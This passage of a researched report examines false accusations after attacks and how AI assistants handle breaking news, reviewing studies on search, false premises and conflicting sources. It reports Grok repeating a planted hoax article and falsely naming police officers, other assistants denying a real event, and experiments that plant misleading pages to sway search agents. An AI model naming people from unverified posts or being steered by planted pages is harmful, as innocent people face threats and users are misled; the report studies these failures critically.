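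Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, tried to stop the speculation about Kharbouch on December 16, three days after the shooting. He said web pages come down for many reasons, and that if the name were relevant to the investigation, police would be looking for that person. The next day, according to Media Matters, the broadcaster Alex Jones was still accusing the police and the university of a cover-up.

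### Large accounts and newsrooms

The false claim that police had named Tripathi came from a misunderstanding of the police radio. An officer spelling out an unrelated name had said "M as in Mike, Mulugeta." At 2:43 a.m., in a tweet quoted by Longreads, Greg Hughes announced that police had identified two suspects on the scanner, "Mike Mulugeta" and Sunil Tripathi. Nobody had said Tripathi's name on the scanner. Reporters then called his family, and his sister missed 58 calls between 3 and 4 a.m. One reporter left a message saying that police had identified her brother on the scanner as a potential suspect. Tripathi's mother wanted to answer the phone in case it was him.

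Cohen's name spread slowly at first. Then, at 11 p.m., Boikov cited "unconfirmed reports" about him in an X post that got more than 400,000 views. At 3 a.m. the influencer Matt Wallace repeated the accusation in a post that X says got more than six million views. Overnight, mentions of Cohen rose from 125 to more than 72,000. Many of the new mentions came from people trying to debunk the claim, so a system that treated the number of mentions as a sign of truth would have counted the corrections as support.

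At 6:15 a.m. Australia's Channel Seven named the "40-year-old lone wolf attacker" as Benjamin Cohen, combining the real attacker's age with the name from the rumor. Seven had not asked Cohen's family for comment, according to The New Daily (2024). Cohen's father at first thought a screenshot of the report was fake, because police had not confirmed the name. Seven has not said publicly where it got the name, but the family says the network blamed a junior social media editor.

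Cohen's accusers then cited Seven as confirmation. The account that had first named him posted a screenshot of Seven's report with the word "CONFIRMED" 50 minutes after police had identified the attacker as Joel Cauchi. Seven later called its identification "a grave mistake" and reached a confidential settlement with Cohen (Nichols, 2024, *Man wrongly identified as Bondi Junction attacker by Seven settles defamation case*). People kept linking Cohen to the attack online after that morning, according to Full Fact's *Sydney student misidentified as Bondi attacker in viral online claims*.

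Politicians and officials helped spread the rumor about Kharbouch, much as Channel Seven had helped spread the one about Cohen. DiResta reports that Harmeet Dhillon, head of the US Justice Department's civil rights division, joined a member of Congress in calling the removal of the pages suspicious. The conservative commentator Jack Posobiec said a source had told him the police were looking into the student. Kharbouch's lawyers did have to answer investigators' questions about where the student was on the day of the shooting. The police never named Kharbouch as a suspect, so the rumor may well have prompted those questions.

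Several of the accusers had worded their claims in ways that let them deny wrongdoing. Boikov said he had acted responsibly because he used the word "unconfirmed". A television host said of Kharbouch, "I'm not saying he's the shooter", and then gave the student's full name. After police had found the real gunman, 0hour1 told Kharbouch, "I never said it was you." By then, Kharbouch had received what he called "non-stop death threats and hate speech".

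### The tip that helped solve the Brown case

On the same Monday that 0hour1 accused Kharbouch, another man, called John in police documents, wrote on Reddit that police should look into a grey Nissan with Florida plates, "possibly a rental". *How a Reddit post blew open the Brown University shooting case* (Barajas, 2025) gives his account from a police affidavit. About two hours before the shooting, John had come across a man in a ground-floor bathroom of the engineering building, dressed too lightly for the weather. He followed the man outside to the Nissan, but the man walked past it and around the block, changing direction whenever they saw each other. John asked the man why he was circling the block when his car was behind him, and the man kept asking why John was harassing him.

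O'Brien (2025) reports in *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* that other Reddit users urged John to contact the FBI, and he said he had. On Tuesday someone sent police an anonymous tip about his post. On Wednesday police released pictures of an unidentified person who had been near the suspect, and within an hour John came forward and said he was the person pictured.

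The police could now look for a particular car. License plate readers had recorded it at least 14 times, starting nearly two weeks before the shooting. Records from a Boston car rental agency led police to Claudio Neves Valente, a 48-year-old former graduate student at Brown. They had little else to identify him by, because the building had many entrances but only two exterior cameras, and no interior camera covered the classroom or the hallways around it, according to the Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026). On Thursday police found him dead in a storage unit in New Hampshire.

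John could have been wrong, since a man who is underdressed and walks in circles may just be lost, or frightened of the stranger following him. But John had noticed the man before the crime, rather than picking him out of thousands of pictures because he resembled someone. John had also seen the man's car. Tripathi's schoolmate knew him but had not seen the bomber, so she could only offer her opinion of a photograph.

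John's post also gave police a lead they could check. If a visiting parent had rented the Nissan, the rental agency's records would probably have shown it, and police could have dropped the lead without the driver's name becoming public. No record could settle whether Kharbouch looked like a masked man, and the name had reached millions of people before anyone in authority considered the question.

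Boston had shown the same contrast. Bystanders and businesses sent police more than 133,000 photographs and videos, and Jeff Bauman, who was injured in the attack, described one of the bombers. In Boston magazine's *How the Marathon Bombings Kickstarted the Crowdsourcing of Crime Investigation*, a former police commissioner credits this material with helping to find the bombers. *Digilantism*, by Johnny Nhan and colleagues, examined posts by people who ran their own investigation on Reddit and concluded that they gave police no significant help, though some had relevant expertise, according to The Living Library's summary.

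Useless private tips can also overwhelm the authorities in a crisis, according to a warning quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Boston bombings* (2013). Even a good tip helps only if someone acts on it. According to ASIS International, students injured at Brown alleged in lawsuits that a custodian had told campus security about Neves Valente's suspicious behavior and that the university had taken no meaningful steps to investigate. The university has since settled those suits privately, according to The Providence Focal's *Brown University Settles Lawsuits Filed by Three Students Injured in 2025 Shooting* (2026).

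### Amateurs working under rules

Reddit's Providence forum was largely free of harmful accusations after the Brown shooting. Its chief moderator remembered the Tripathi case and told O'Brien that the forum was wary of starting a witch hunt. The photojournalist Marcus DiPaola had proposed a similar standard in 2013, when he posted principles of journalism on Reddit during the search for the Boston bombers. His list of unethical things to share included the names of suspects, victims and people who had just been in the area. His advice evidently didn't stop the accusation against Tripathi.

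The Sedition Hunters are probably the best-known amateurs to have adopted such a rule. They formed on Twitter to identify people who took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. For *Sedition Hunters* (2023), Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues collected 321,662 tweets carrying the group's hashtag, posted by 65,282 users over a year. They used software to sort the original tweets into topics, read at least 100 tweets from each topic they discussed, and mapped who reposted whom.

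The typical post showed a picture of an unidentified person, asked anyone who recognized them to contact the FBI, and told readers not to post names. To keep track of hundreds of people, the group used the FBI's reference numbers or nicknames based on appearance, such as #lordlonghair. They kept shared spreadsheets, and one website put more than 8,000 videos on a map in chronological order. Another let users search for similar faces, but its creator deliberately didn't connect the faces to names. A few accounts ran most of this work. Only 1.6% of the accounts in the repost network had links to more than ten others, and the main account never reposted anyone.

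The group's work contributed to many arrests and court cases. But Yu and colleagues did not measure how often the group misidentified people, and they warned that nothing prevented a member from posting a name. The Sedition Hunters had an easier task than the people looking for the Brown gunman. Many of their targets had been filmed during the attack, often with their faces visible, and the group could work for months.

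Experts can control an amateur investigation much more tightly when everyone is in the same room. *CrowdSolve* (Venkatagiri, Gautam and Luther, 2021) describes an event in Seattle where more than 250 true-crime fans paid $329 to $799 each to work on two old cases, a disappearance and a death. The researchers observed for about 60 hours and interviewed 30 people. Attendees signed confidentiality agreements and received printed case files, which the organizers collected and counted every evening. Retired investigators and other specialists taught the attendees and set questions for teams of eight to ten people to answer. The experts kept the right to draw conclusions, and the police received the results in a report.

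Venkatagiri and colleagues concluded that the attendees had produced useful leads and that the victims' families felt supported. Both cases were still unsolved when the researchers wrote. One organizer spent 350 to 400 hours getting the files into order, which would be impossible in the first hours after an attack.

A third project trained the crowd in advance. Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther (2024), in *OSINT Research Studios*, taught 30 students over a semester to find and verify publicly available information. Five professionals, including journalists, fact-checkers and people from law enforcement, then gave them parts of real investigations. The professionals praised the students' speed, the quality of their work and how well they adapted to feedback. This is encouraging, but the evaluation relied on the professionals' opinions and did not compare the students' error rate with that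 of an untrained crowd.

### Which safeguards an AI system has

None of these studies compared the same crowd with and without a particular safeguard, so ranking the safeguards is a matter of judgment. Keeping names out of public posts and sending leads to someone who could check them probably mattered most. The Sedition Hunters did both, while the people who accused Tripathi, Cohen and Kharbouch did neither.

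AI companies could enforce the rule about names better than any crowd, because a developer can apply it to every conversation and use software to check each answer for an accusation before the user sees it. The false names in the Kirk case show that the companies had not done this reliably by September 2025. But copies of a single model will also tend to make the same mistake for everyone who asks, whereas some people in the thread about Tripathi argued against the match.

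Most assistants cannot search rental records or police cameras, and they have no one to send a lead to. An assistant could still do what Reddit users did for John. If someone describes a strange encounter near the scene, it can give them the police tip line number without judging whether anyone is guilty.

An AI system also has no observations of its own, so it depends on other people's. It can try to separate posts by people who describe meeting someone from posts by people who compare photographs, though anyone can invent an encounter. Relying on established news outlets would not have protected Cohen, because for more than two hours, between Channel Seven's report and the police announcement, a system that trusted a national broadcaster would have had reason to name him.

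Specialists chose the questions at CrowdSolve, whereas an assistant gets its questions from users, who may upload two pictures and ask whether they show the same man. An agent working for a police analyst or a newsroom would be closer to the CrowdSolve arrangement if the person receiving its leads checked them, which nobody at Channel Seven seems to have done with Cohen's name.

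## Searching for an event that is only hours old

An assistant gets almost all its information about a new attack from web searches. To answer well, it has to recognize that it needs to search, find a page that answers the question, check the question's assumptions, and judge which claims are reliable when pages disagree. Assistants have become good at finding a fact once a newsroom has published it. They are less reliable at the other steps, which researchers have also tested less.

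### Noticing that a question is about something new

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas early on January 3, 2026. A few hours later, after President Trump had announced the capture, a reporter for WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* asked the free versions of four AI assistants, "Why did the United States invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?"

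Google's Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources. Anthropic's Claude first replied that the attack hadn't happened as of its training cutoff, then searched the web and summarized the morning's news with links. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the premise. Accurate reports were already online by then, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

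Training cutoffs can't fully explain the denials, although WIRED called them expected behavior because a model has no information about events after its training ended. ChatGPT's model had a cutoff of September 2024. The cutoffs for Claude and Gemini were only about four months later, still a year before the raid, yet both answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a retest on January 5, in which ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Marcus got a correct answer only a couple of hours after the failure and suspected that OpenAI had patched this one problem, which the retests can't rule out. Republic World (2026), which put its own questions to four assistants at about the same time, also found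 most of them accurate.

Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't search for every question. An automated router decides which model and tools to use based on the question's wording and context. The companies don't disclose how their routers work. A router can wrongly classify a subject as covered by the model's training, an easy mistake with a president who had been in office for years. Words such as "today" or "latest" probably make a search more likely, but someone who has just heard about an attack may type only a name.

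Perplexity's failure had a more specific cause. A spokesperson told WIRED that its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a "lower-tier model". Real crises often sound made up, so a system that routes questions this way will spend less effort checking true events that seem implausible.

Developers can also influence searching through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, compared the two prompts that companies had published. Grok's prompt included the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." Claude's gave a cutoff date and instructed the model to direct users to web search for anything later. Taken literally, Grok's instruction would remove the main reason to search. But Grok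 searched very effectively in the study's tests, and the researchers don't claim that the prompts caused any difference in performance.

A model that doesn't search may deny a real event, but it may also confirm one that never happened. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models to judge Chinese news stories and rumors. One rumor held that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model replied that it was "Not a rumor" and cited a police report and the local government, although the police had found that no such case existed. Of the 4,891 flawed explanations that Guo and colleagues examined, 1,703 contained fabricated facts, the most common fault.

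Claude's answer about Maduro suggests that a better rule is to search when a question describes an event the model has no record of. Having no record of the event is very weak evidence that it didn't happen this morning.

### Finding the right page

Suzgun and colleagues measured how well assistants find facts that are only hours old. Each day from February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash used these to write 25 multiple-choice questions per service each day, 2,100 in all. Each asked for a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and had five options, with plausible wrong answers. Six assistants answered every question with web search on, usually within 24 hours of publication.

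Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 95.6% correct, followed by Grok 4 with 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro with 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. The best scores are a big improvement on those from an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes, where the top systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024.

People don't usually offer an assistant five possible answers, so the team repeated one day's questions in April with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 71% without them. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points and GPT-4o mini about 22. Three language models graded the open answers and were told to mark a hedged non-answer, such as "I could not find...", as wrong. That was reasonable because every question had an answer, but the drop therefore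 combines false statements with admissions of failure, which have very different consequences when the question is who killed someone.

Much of the models' accuracy came from search. Without it, their accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4 dropped the most, by 46 percentage points, and GPT-5 the least, by 31. The scores were still well above the 20% expected from random guessing, presumably because many questions were about new developments in familiar stories. This makes it hard to notice when an assistant hasn't searched, because it will still be right fairly often.

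Suzgun's team had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them the assistant had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details, so retrieval failures caused 71.5% of the errors. For one Hindi question, for example, the BBC article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English-language sources put the figure at 10–12%. A model that relied on an English page could report its figure accurately and still get the question wrong. When an assistant did reach a correct source, it almost always took the right answer from it.

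This kind of error could easily cause a false accusation. In the first hour after the Bondi Beach attack, a search for "Bondi attacker" would have found many accurate pages about Joel Cauchi, the Bondi Junction attacker of the year before. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes a deliberate version of the problem, in which researchers add pages to an agent's search results that are true and closely match the question but don't answer it. Such pages may be harder to filter out than misinformation because they are accurate.

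Some of the rarer errors matter especially in a crisis. In 67 answers, or about one in 190, the assistant attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place. Google's summary may have made this error when it called a bystander the FBI's person of interest. In another 23 answers, the assistant dropped or misapplied an important qualifier, for instance by treating something "proposed" as "enacted". Calling a "person of interest" a "suspect" would be the same mistake. The counts are approximate because all three models gave the same cause for only 54.5% of the errors.

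Every assistant did worst in Hindi. The average Hindi score was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services, and Hindi scores ranged from 90.0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 54.6% for GPT-4o mini. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches returned English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap reflects BBC Hindi's heavier coverage of local stories. The team also sent all its questions from servers in the United States, which may have skewed the results toward English. Still, police in a Hindi-speaking town will probably make their first statement in Hindi, and an assistant that reads mostly English pages may miss it.

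An assistant may also be unable to use the best source. The BBC blocks many AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Claude never cited the BBC but still answered 90% of the questions, so other outlets must have carried most of the same facts. Other outlets may not have those facts in the first hour, when perhaps one local newsroom has the story. Across the six assistants, there was no significant relationship between citing sources and being right, so a user can't judge an answer by how often the assistant provides links.

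### Checking what the question assumes

People asking about a crisis often have some facts wrong, but the questions in the main test contained no deliberate errors. For four days, Suzgun and colleagues also asked questions about US and Canadian news with a detail deliberately changed. One question was what share of the Project 2025 policy plan the White House had begun or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The BBC article gave a figure, 53%, but credited a different organization. Another was about the makeup of a group of six avalanche survivors, when the article had described the nine people who died. The assistants had a sixth option, that there was not enough information to answer. To score, they had to reject the false premise or recover the true facts despite it.

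| Assistant | Correct, ordinary US and Canada questions | Correct, false-premise questions | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 19% | 36% |

Three of the assistants scored almost the same on ordinary questions but very differently on questions with false premises, where GPT-5 did barely better than a random guess among six options. Noticing the error and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Claude noticed most of the false premises but often chose a wrong option anyway, while Grok often found the right facts without saying that the question was wrong. Noticing the error probably matters more to someone who is falsely accused, because a reader who learns that the question is wrong has at least some reason to doubt the rest.

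The most dangerous way to ask about a crime is "Why did X do it?", because the question presupposes that X is guilty. An assistant that answers it directly repeats the accusation, even if it hedges carefully about the motive. "Who did it?" names no suspect, and "Did X do it?" prompts the assistant to check whether X is guilty.

The question also skews the search. An assistant may turn it into a query such as "X motive", and most pages that discuss X's motive will be by people who already think X is guilty. A news report that police have named no one might not mention X, so the search could miss it. The assistant then finds only pages that agree with one another. Suzgun's team observed that models accept a user's version of events and then gather information that fits it. They didn't test accusations of crime, so the danger here is an inference.

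WIRED's question about Maduro had the same form, but its premise was true, and the two assistants that rejected it were wrong. A system that rejects every premise it doesn't recognize will protect an innocent X but also deny that Maduro was captured, while one that accepts every premise will get the capture right but also accuse X. The assistant should instead check the premise before explaining why X did it. It should first search for whether the attack happened and whether police have named anyone, leaving X's name out of the search.

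### What the news test leaves open

Suzgun's test covered settled facts. A BBC journalist had already published the answer to every question, whereas in the early hours of an attack no answer has been published. BBC stories are also easy to find on the web, except where the BBC blocks crawlers, and other outlets cover many of the same stories. The researchers had no time to test human readers on the same questions. The false-premise test was small, with 100 questions per assistant, all in English. The companies have since released newer models. The 90% scores show that assistants can find a published fact quickly, but they are very little help in estimating how often an assistant would name the wrong person when no such fact has been published.

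Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study with quite different results. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources as failures, and by that standard 90% of the election answers failed. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a full answer can go wrong in many more ways than a choice among five options.

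*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports better results from a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims before and after publishing its fact checks. Multiple models gave false answers both times, so publishing a correction evidently doesn't ensure that an assistant will find or use it.

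### Edward Crabtree and the data void

The false story that a man called Edward Crabtree had disarmed one of the Bondi Beach gunmen came from a single article on The Daily, a website that imitated The Daily Aus, a real news outlet for young Australians. Someone had registered the site's address that same day through a service in Iceland, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025). The article looked professional. Its byline was "Rebecca Chen", who was described as a senior crime reporter, according to EBU Spotlight, and it quoted Crabtree from his hospital bed. A news report in the AI Incident Database says the article began to spread when the attack was barely over.

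Information Age traced Grok's first mistake to early Monday morning, several hours after a television network had named the bystander as Ahmed al-Ahmed. When a user asked for the hero's real name, Grok correctly answered al-Ahmed. A second user then gave it the contents of the fake article, and Grok said that Crabtree had tackled the gunman, that the prime minister had visited him and that he was in line for a bravery medal. It later contradicted a post praising al-Ahmed and brought up Crabtree to someone asking about a children's book. Users kept correcting it, and its answers gradually improved. When Information Age asked, Grok named al-Ahmed and explained where the Crabtree story had come from. xAI answered AFP's questions about the errors with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies", according to the AFP report in The Standard.

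A data void is a search topic on which few or no reliable pages exist yet, so unreliable ones fill the results. Whether a search falls into one depends on its wording as well as on the event. By Monday morning, a search for the Bondi hero should have found good reports about al-Ahmed, but a search for Edward Crabtree would mostly have found the hoax and people repeating it. Until reporters began to debunk the story, they had no reason to mention a man who didn't exist. A user who supplies a false name can therefore lead an assistant into a data void even when the event is well covered. The same could happen with the name of any private person who has never been in the news.

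When little has been published about an event, copies of one invented story can look like several separate reports. Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* found screenshots of the invented article in posts on X, and one post with the false name had more than 2,000 reposts. The journalist Ben Collins, quoted by The Sydney Morning Herald, wrote that AI agents and "slop aggregation sites" had picked up the story. An independent source has its own access to the facts, such as a reporter who has spoken to al-Ahmed's family. Ten newspapers quoting one police statement also amount to a single source about what happened, although it is a much better one.

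The Crabtree article was a planted page, meaning one that somebody writes so that others will find and believe it. Several things about it should have aroused suspicion:

- The website was less than a day old. Information Age found only one other working article on it, and most of its links led nowhere.
- Startup Daily reported that none of its writers existed anywhere else.
- The article put the attack at 2:47 p.m. on Saturday. Police said it began at 6:40 p.m. on Sunday, as AAP's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* pointed out.
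- It quoted praise from the prime minister that he had never given.

Software could check most of these signs. A more careful hoaxer would have copied the time from the police statement and could have bought an older web address. A new website isn't always fake, since people sometimes set up a page to help find missing relatives. But a day-old news site that gets the day of the attack wrong shouldn't outweigh a national broadcaster.

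Missing timestamps are a more ordinary problem. "Police have no one in custody" and "police have arrested a man" can both be true if one was published three hours after the other. If a page shows only a date, an assistant can't tell whether it contradicts another page or updates it. Some pages show the time of the last edit without showing what changed. Suzgun's team found models confusing the date of an event with the date of publication. They listed confusion about time as the main cause of only 1.8% of errors, but thought this was an undercount because such confusion often contributed to errors they had put in other categories.

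As in the Brown University case, even a correct name can lead to the wrong person. One of the alleged Bondi attackers, Naveed Akram, shares his name with a 30-year-old Pakistani man who lives in the same state. People circulated the innocent man's photograph as the gunman's, and CBS News picked up the claim, according to The Sydney Morning Herald.

### How models choose between sources that disagree

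Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested something close to the Crabtree problem in *Synthetic Web*. They had GPT-5 generate four imaginary worlds with 15,476 news articles and other pages on 77 websites, and wrote 587 questions about them. Since the people and events were invented, no model could know the answers from training, just as none can know about an attack that happened this morning. They then placed one false but convincing article at the top of the first search results. Like the Crabtree article, it contained invented details such as statistics and quotations. The true pages remained available, and several supported the right answer.

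GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when its search results included a false article. The agents could make up to 100 rounds of searches and page visits, but they rarely searched further when the evidence conflicted, and they stayed highly confident when they were wrong. All six models came from OpenAI and are now old. The test was harsher than an ordinary search because the researchers wrote each false article to mislead on that particular question and always ranked it first. But searching in the first hours of an event is harder in one respect, because there may be no accurate page to find yet.

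Other studies have used more realistic web material. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers with and without Google Search and found that searching often made the agent more willing to endorse risky medical treatments, frequently because it had read anecdotal blogs. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested whether research agents would reach a chosen false conclusion when their sources included credible-looking false pages with no hidden commands or other tricks. Its subtitle, "Misleading Knowledge Induces False Conclusions", gives the result. Researchers have good reason not to plant falsehoods on the live web, but this limits what they can learn about breaking news. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested agents on stored search results and notes that this setup couldn't capture live rankings or signals of how fresh a page is.

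None of these experiments explains what a model looks for in a source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated that question. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. First they measured how likely each model was to choose version A when neither table had a source. Then they credited each table to a different source and measured again:

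source preference = P(A, with both sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

A positive result means that naming the sources moved the model toward version A. Across 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables, the models generally gave most weight to government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. The newspapers were fictional and had no record of accuracy, so an official-looking name, such as "The [Place] Herald", was enough to gain the models' trust. If assistants work the same way, anyone can make a website more credible to them by giving it a newspaper's name.

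The models also favored social media accounts with more followers. Follower counts would have been a poor guide to accuracy after Bondi, when Laura Loomer and the pollster Rasmussen Reports were among those spreading false claims about al-Ahmed's background, according to Indicator.

Repetition overturned the models' preference for official sources. When the researchers showed the table from a social media account twice, all the models came to prefer that account's version to the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. The average shift was 30 points. Identical tables from two different accounts produced a similar shift of 34 points. But when the researchers named both accounts above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version.

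So the models responded mostly to repeated text, and hardly at all to how many people it came from. In a crisis they should do nearly the opposite, giving a lot of weight to a second witness and none to a second copy of the same text.

Schuster and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in one comparison and kept 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government source. The researchers also let the models say that the question couldn't be answered, which was arguably the right response to two equally plausible tables, but most models seldom did. The models were small or medium-sized and made a forced choice with no chance to reason or search, so the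 figures may not apply to today's assistants.

Another way to weigh a claim is to compare it with data that doesn't come from rumors on the web. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) did this for more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*. They gave a language model each post along with the US Geological Survey's estimate of the damage at that location. The model rated the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence from 0 to 100. For example, a report of collapsed buildings would be plausible near the epicenter but doubtful far away.

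Douglas and colleagues wanted to learn whether the ratings varied and whether they changed the resulting reports, which takes less evidence than showing that the ratings were right. No official database estimates who carried out a shooting, either, but an assistant can check other details in an article that accuses someone, such as the time and place of the attack. The Crabtree article would have failed that check.

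### A search procedure for the early hours

The evidence supports a procedure along these lines, though some steps rest on much firmer ground than others.

1. Search whenever a question concerns a possible attack, death or disaster, or describes an event the model has no record of. The value of searching is well tested: switching it off cost Suzgun's assistants 31 to 46 points. Rules for deciding when to search remain largely untested in public, because the companies don't disclose how their routers work.

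2. Separate what the question asks from what it assumes. Search first for whether the event happened and whether police have named anyone, without using a name that the user supplied. Researchers have measured how badly assistants handle false premises, but none of the experiments here tests this remedy.

3. Confirm that each page is about this event, by matching the date and place, and search in the local language. The Hindi results and the large share of errors from nearby pages show why this is necessary. They don't show how much it would help.

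4. Record when each page appeared and when the system fetched it, and put the reports in order before deciding that they conflict. This step is untested here, and tests that use stored pages are a poor way to examine it.

5. Trace each claim to whoever had access to the facts, and combine the copies. Schuster and colleagues came closest to testing this when they merged two identical tables and the effect of repetition nearly disappeared. Real copies are harder to merge, because people reword them, crop them and post them as screenshots.

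6. Compare the page's other details with facts that officials have already settled, and check the age of the site. Douglas and colleagues have built a version for earthquakes, but haven't shown that its ratings are accurate. Fact-checkers did the same by hand with the Crabtree article.

7. If the sources still conflict, search again, and if no independent source settles the matter, leave it open. Shah and Ozgur found that models rarely did the first, and Schuster and colleagues found that most rarely did the second when they had the option. Whether a developer can make them do both reliably during a live event is unknown.

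None of the studies here tests all these steps together during a real crisis. The steps would probably have stopped the Crabtree story, whose only source was a day-old website that gave the wrong day for the attack. They would have helped less against Channel Seven's false report about Benjamin Cohen, where the main warning would have come from step 2, since a search for a police statement would have shown that police had not yet named anyone.

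## Deciding whether to name a person

When a search turns up a name, the system still has to decide whether to put it in the answer. In June 2026, nine months after the Kirk errors, Grok again made the wrong decision, this time in a case where a court had already jailed the killer. People wanted to know which police officers appeared in a video.

### Christi Hill and the Nowak footage

In December 2025, Vickrum Digwa stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student at the University of Southampton in England, who was on his way home from a night out. Digwa told the police at the scene that he was the victim of a racist attack, and they handcuffed Nowak as he lay dying. Hampshire police later released footage in which Nowak says he has been stabbed and an officer replies, "I don't think you have mate". The footage set off protests and a national argument about policing.

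The force didn't name the officers, but people on social media soon misidentified them as Christi Hill and Tristan Parsons. Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online* reports that the pictures in these posts seem to come from old articles about the pair's nomination for a national bravery award. The Hampshire Police Federation, a staff association, confirmed that neither was involved. Hill had left the force in April 2024, about 20 months before the killing.

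Grok repeated both names. In a post quoted in a Sky News report carried by Q Radio, it attributed Hill's name to "Public reports and identifications", gave a second name and said a third officer was unidentified. The last detail makes the post sound careful, as though somebody had worked through the footage. X didn't answer Full Fact's questions, so it isn't clear what Grok had retrieved. But the "identifications" were probably just posts on X, since the police had identified nobody and Hill wrote that her name had spread on social media "and now by AI platforms such as Grok".

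Hill described the effects in Full Fact's *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*. At first she saw one or two nasty comments and wasn't much bothered. Four or five hours later, thousands of people were posting about the supposed officers, and some wrote that she shouldn't be alive. At times, searching her name brought up claims that she was a murderer. The police moved her to a safe location. Britain's home secretary said a male officer wrongly linked to the case also had to relocate with his family. In *How Elon Musk doxxed an innocent man to ‘create havoc’*, Baggs, Maitlis and Sopel report that Musk, whose company makes Grok, asked on X about one of the two misidentified people, "When is this scumbag going to prison?"

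Grok later posted that it had made an error, and the original post seems to have disappeared. No one can tell how much of the abuse came from people who had read that post, since the names were already spreading. Euronews' *Police officers in hiding and false images* (2026) reports that the case was also attracting other falsehoods, including manipulated images. Hill complained in particular that people were using Grok to check facts while it was "fuelling false information".

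Grok's post placed Hill in a video but didn't accuse her of a crime. Readers made that accusation themselves. A filter that looks for words such as "killer" or "suspect" would have let the post through, so a rule about naming has to cover officers, witnesses and bystanders as well as culprits. As in the Tripathi and Kozak cases, the accusation came soon after the authorities had released pictures of people without naming them.

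Grok made a similar mistake after a three-year-old boy was injured in a crocodile enclosure at an English zoo. Police had arrested a 30-year-old man over the incident but hadn't named him. Full Fact's *Incorrect name for crocodile attack arrest circulates online* found that Grok had shared a false name from social media and later called it "unverified social media speculation".

### What a match is worth

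An invented case shows how much copied posts and independent evidence should add to a resemblance. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose 5,000 men fit the description of an attacker, and one of them did it. Somebody compares their pictures with a blurred image from the scene. The culprit has a 90% chance of looking like the image, and each innocent man has a 1% chance. About 50 of the 4,999 innocent men will then look like it. If all we know about a man is that he fits the description and matches the image, the probability that he is guilty is

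0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 49.99) ≈ 1.8%

Now suppose 10,000 people post the match. They have all seen the same two pictures and know nothing else about the man, so they would post it whether he was guilty or not, and the probability of his guilt stays at 1.8%. A system that counted these posts as separate identifications would multiply the odds of guilt by 90 for each additional post (the 90% chance divided by the 1% chance). Counting the match twice would raise the probability to 62%, and counting it three times would raise it to 99%.

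A different kind of evidence can greatly change the probability of guilt. Suppose a parking record puts the man's car at the scene, and such a record is 1,000 times more likely if he is guilty than if he is innocent. His odds of guilt rise from 0.018 to 18, a probability of about 95%. This calculation holds only if the record is independent of the resemblance. A witness who identifies him after seeing his face all over the internet adds much less, and the deleted web pages in the Kharbouch case added nothing.

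Is 95% enough to name him? At that level, about one man in 19 would be innocent. Naming him does more good than harm on average only if

probability of guilt × benefit of a correct name > probability of innocence × harm of a false one

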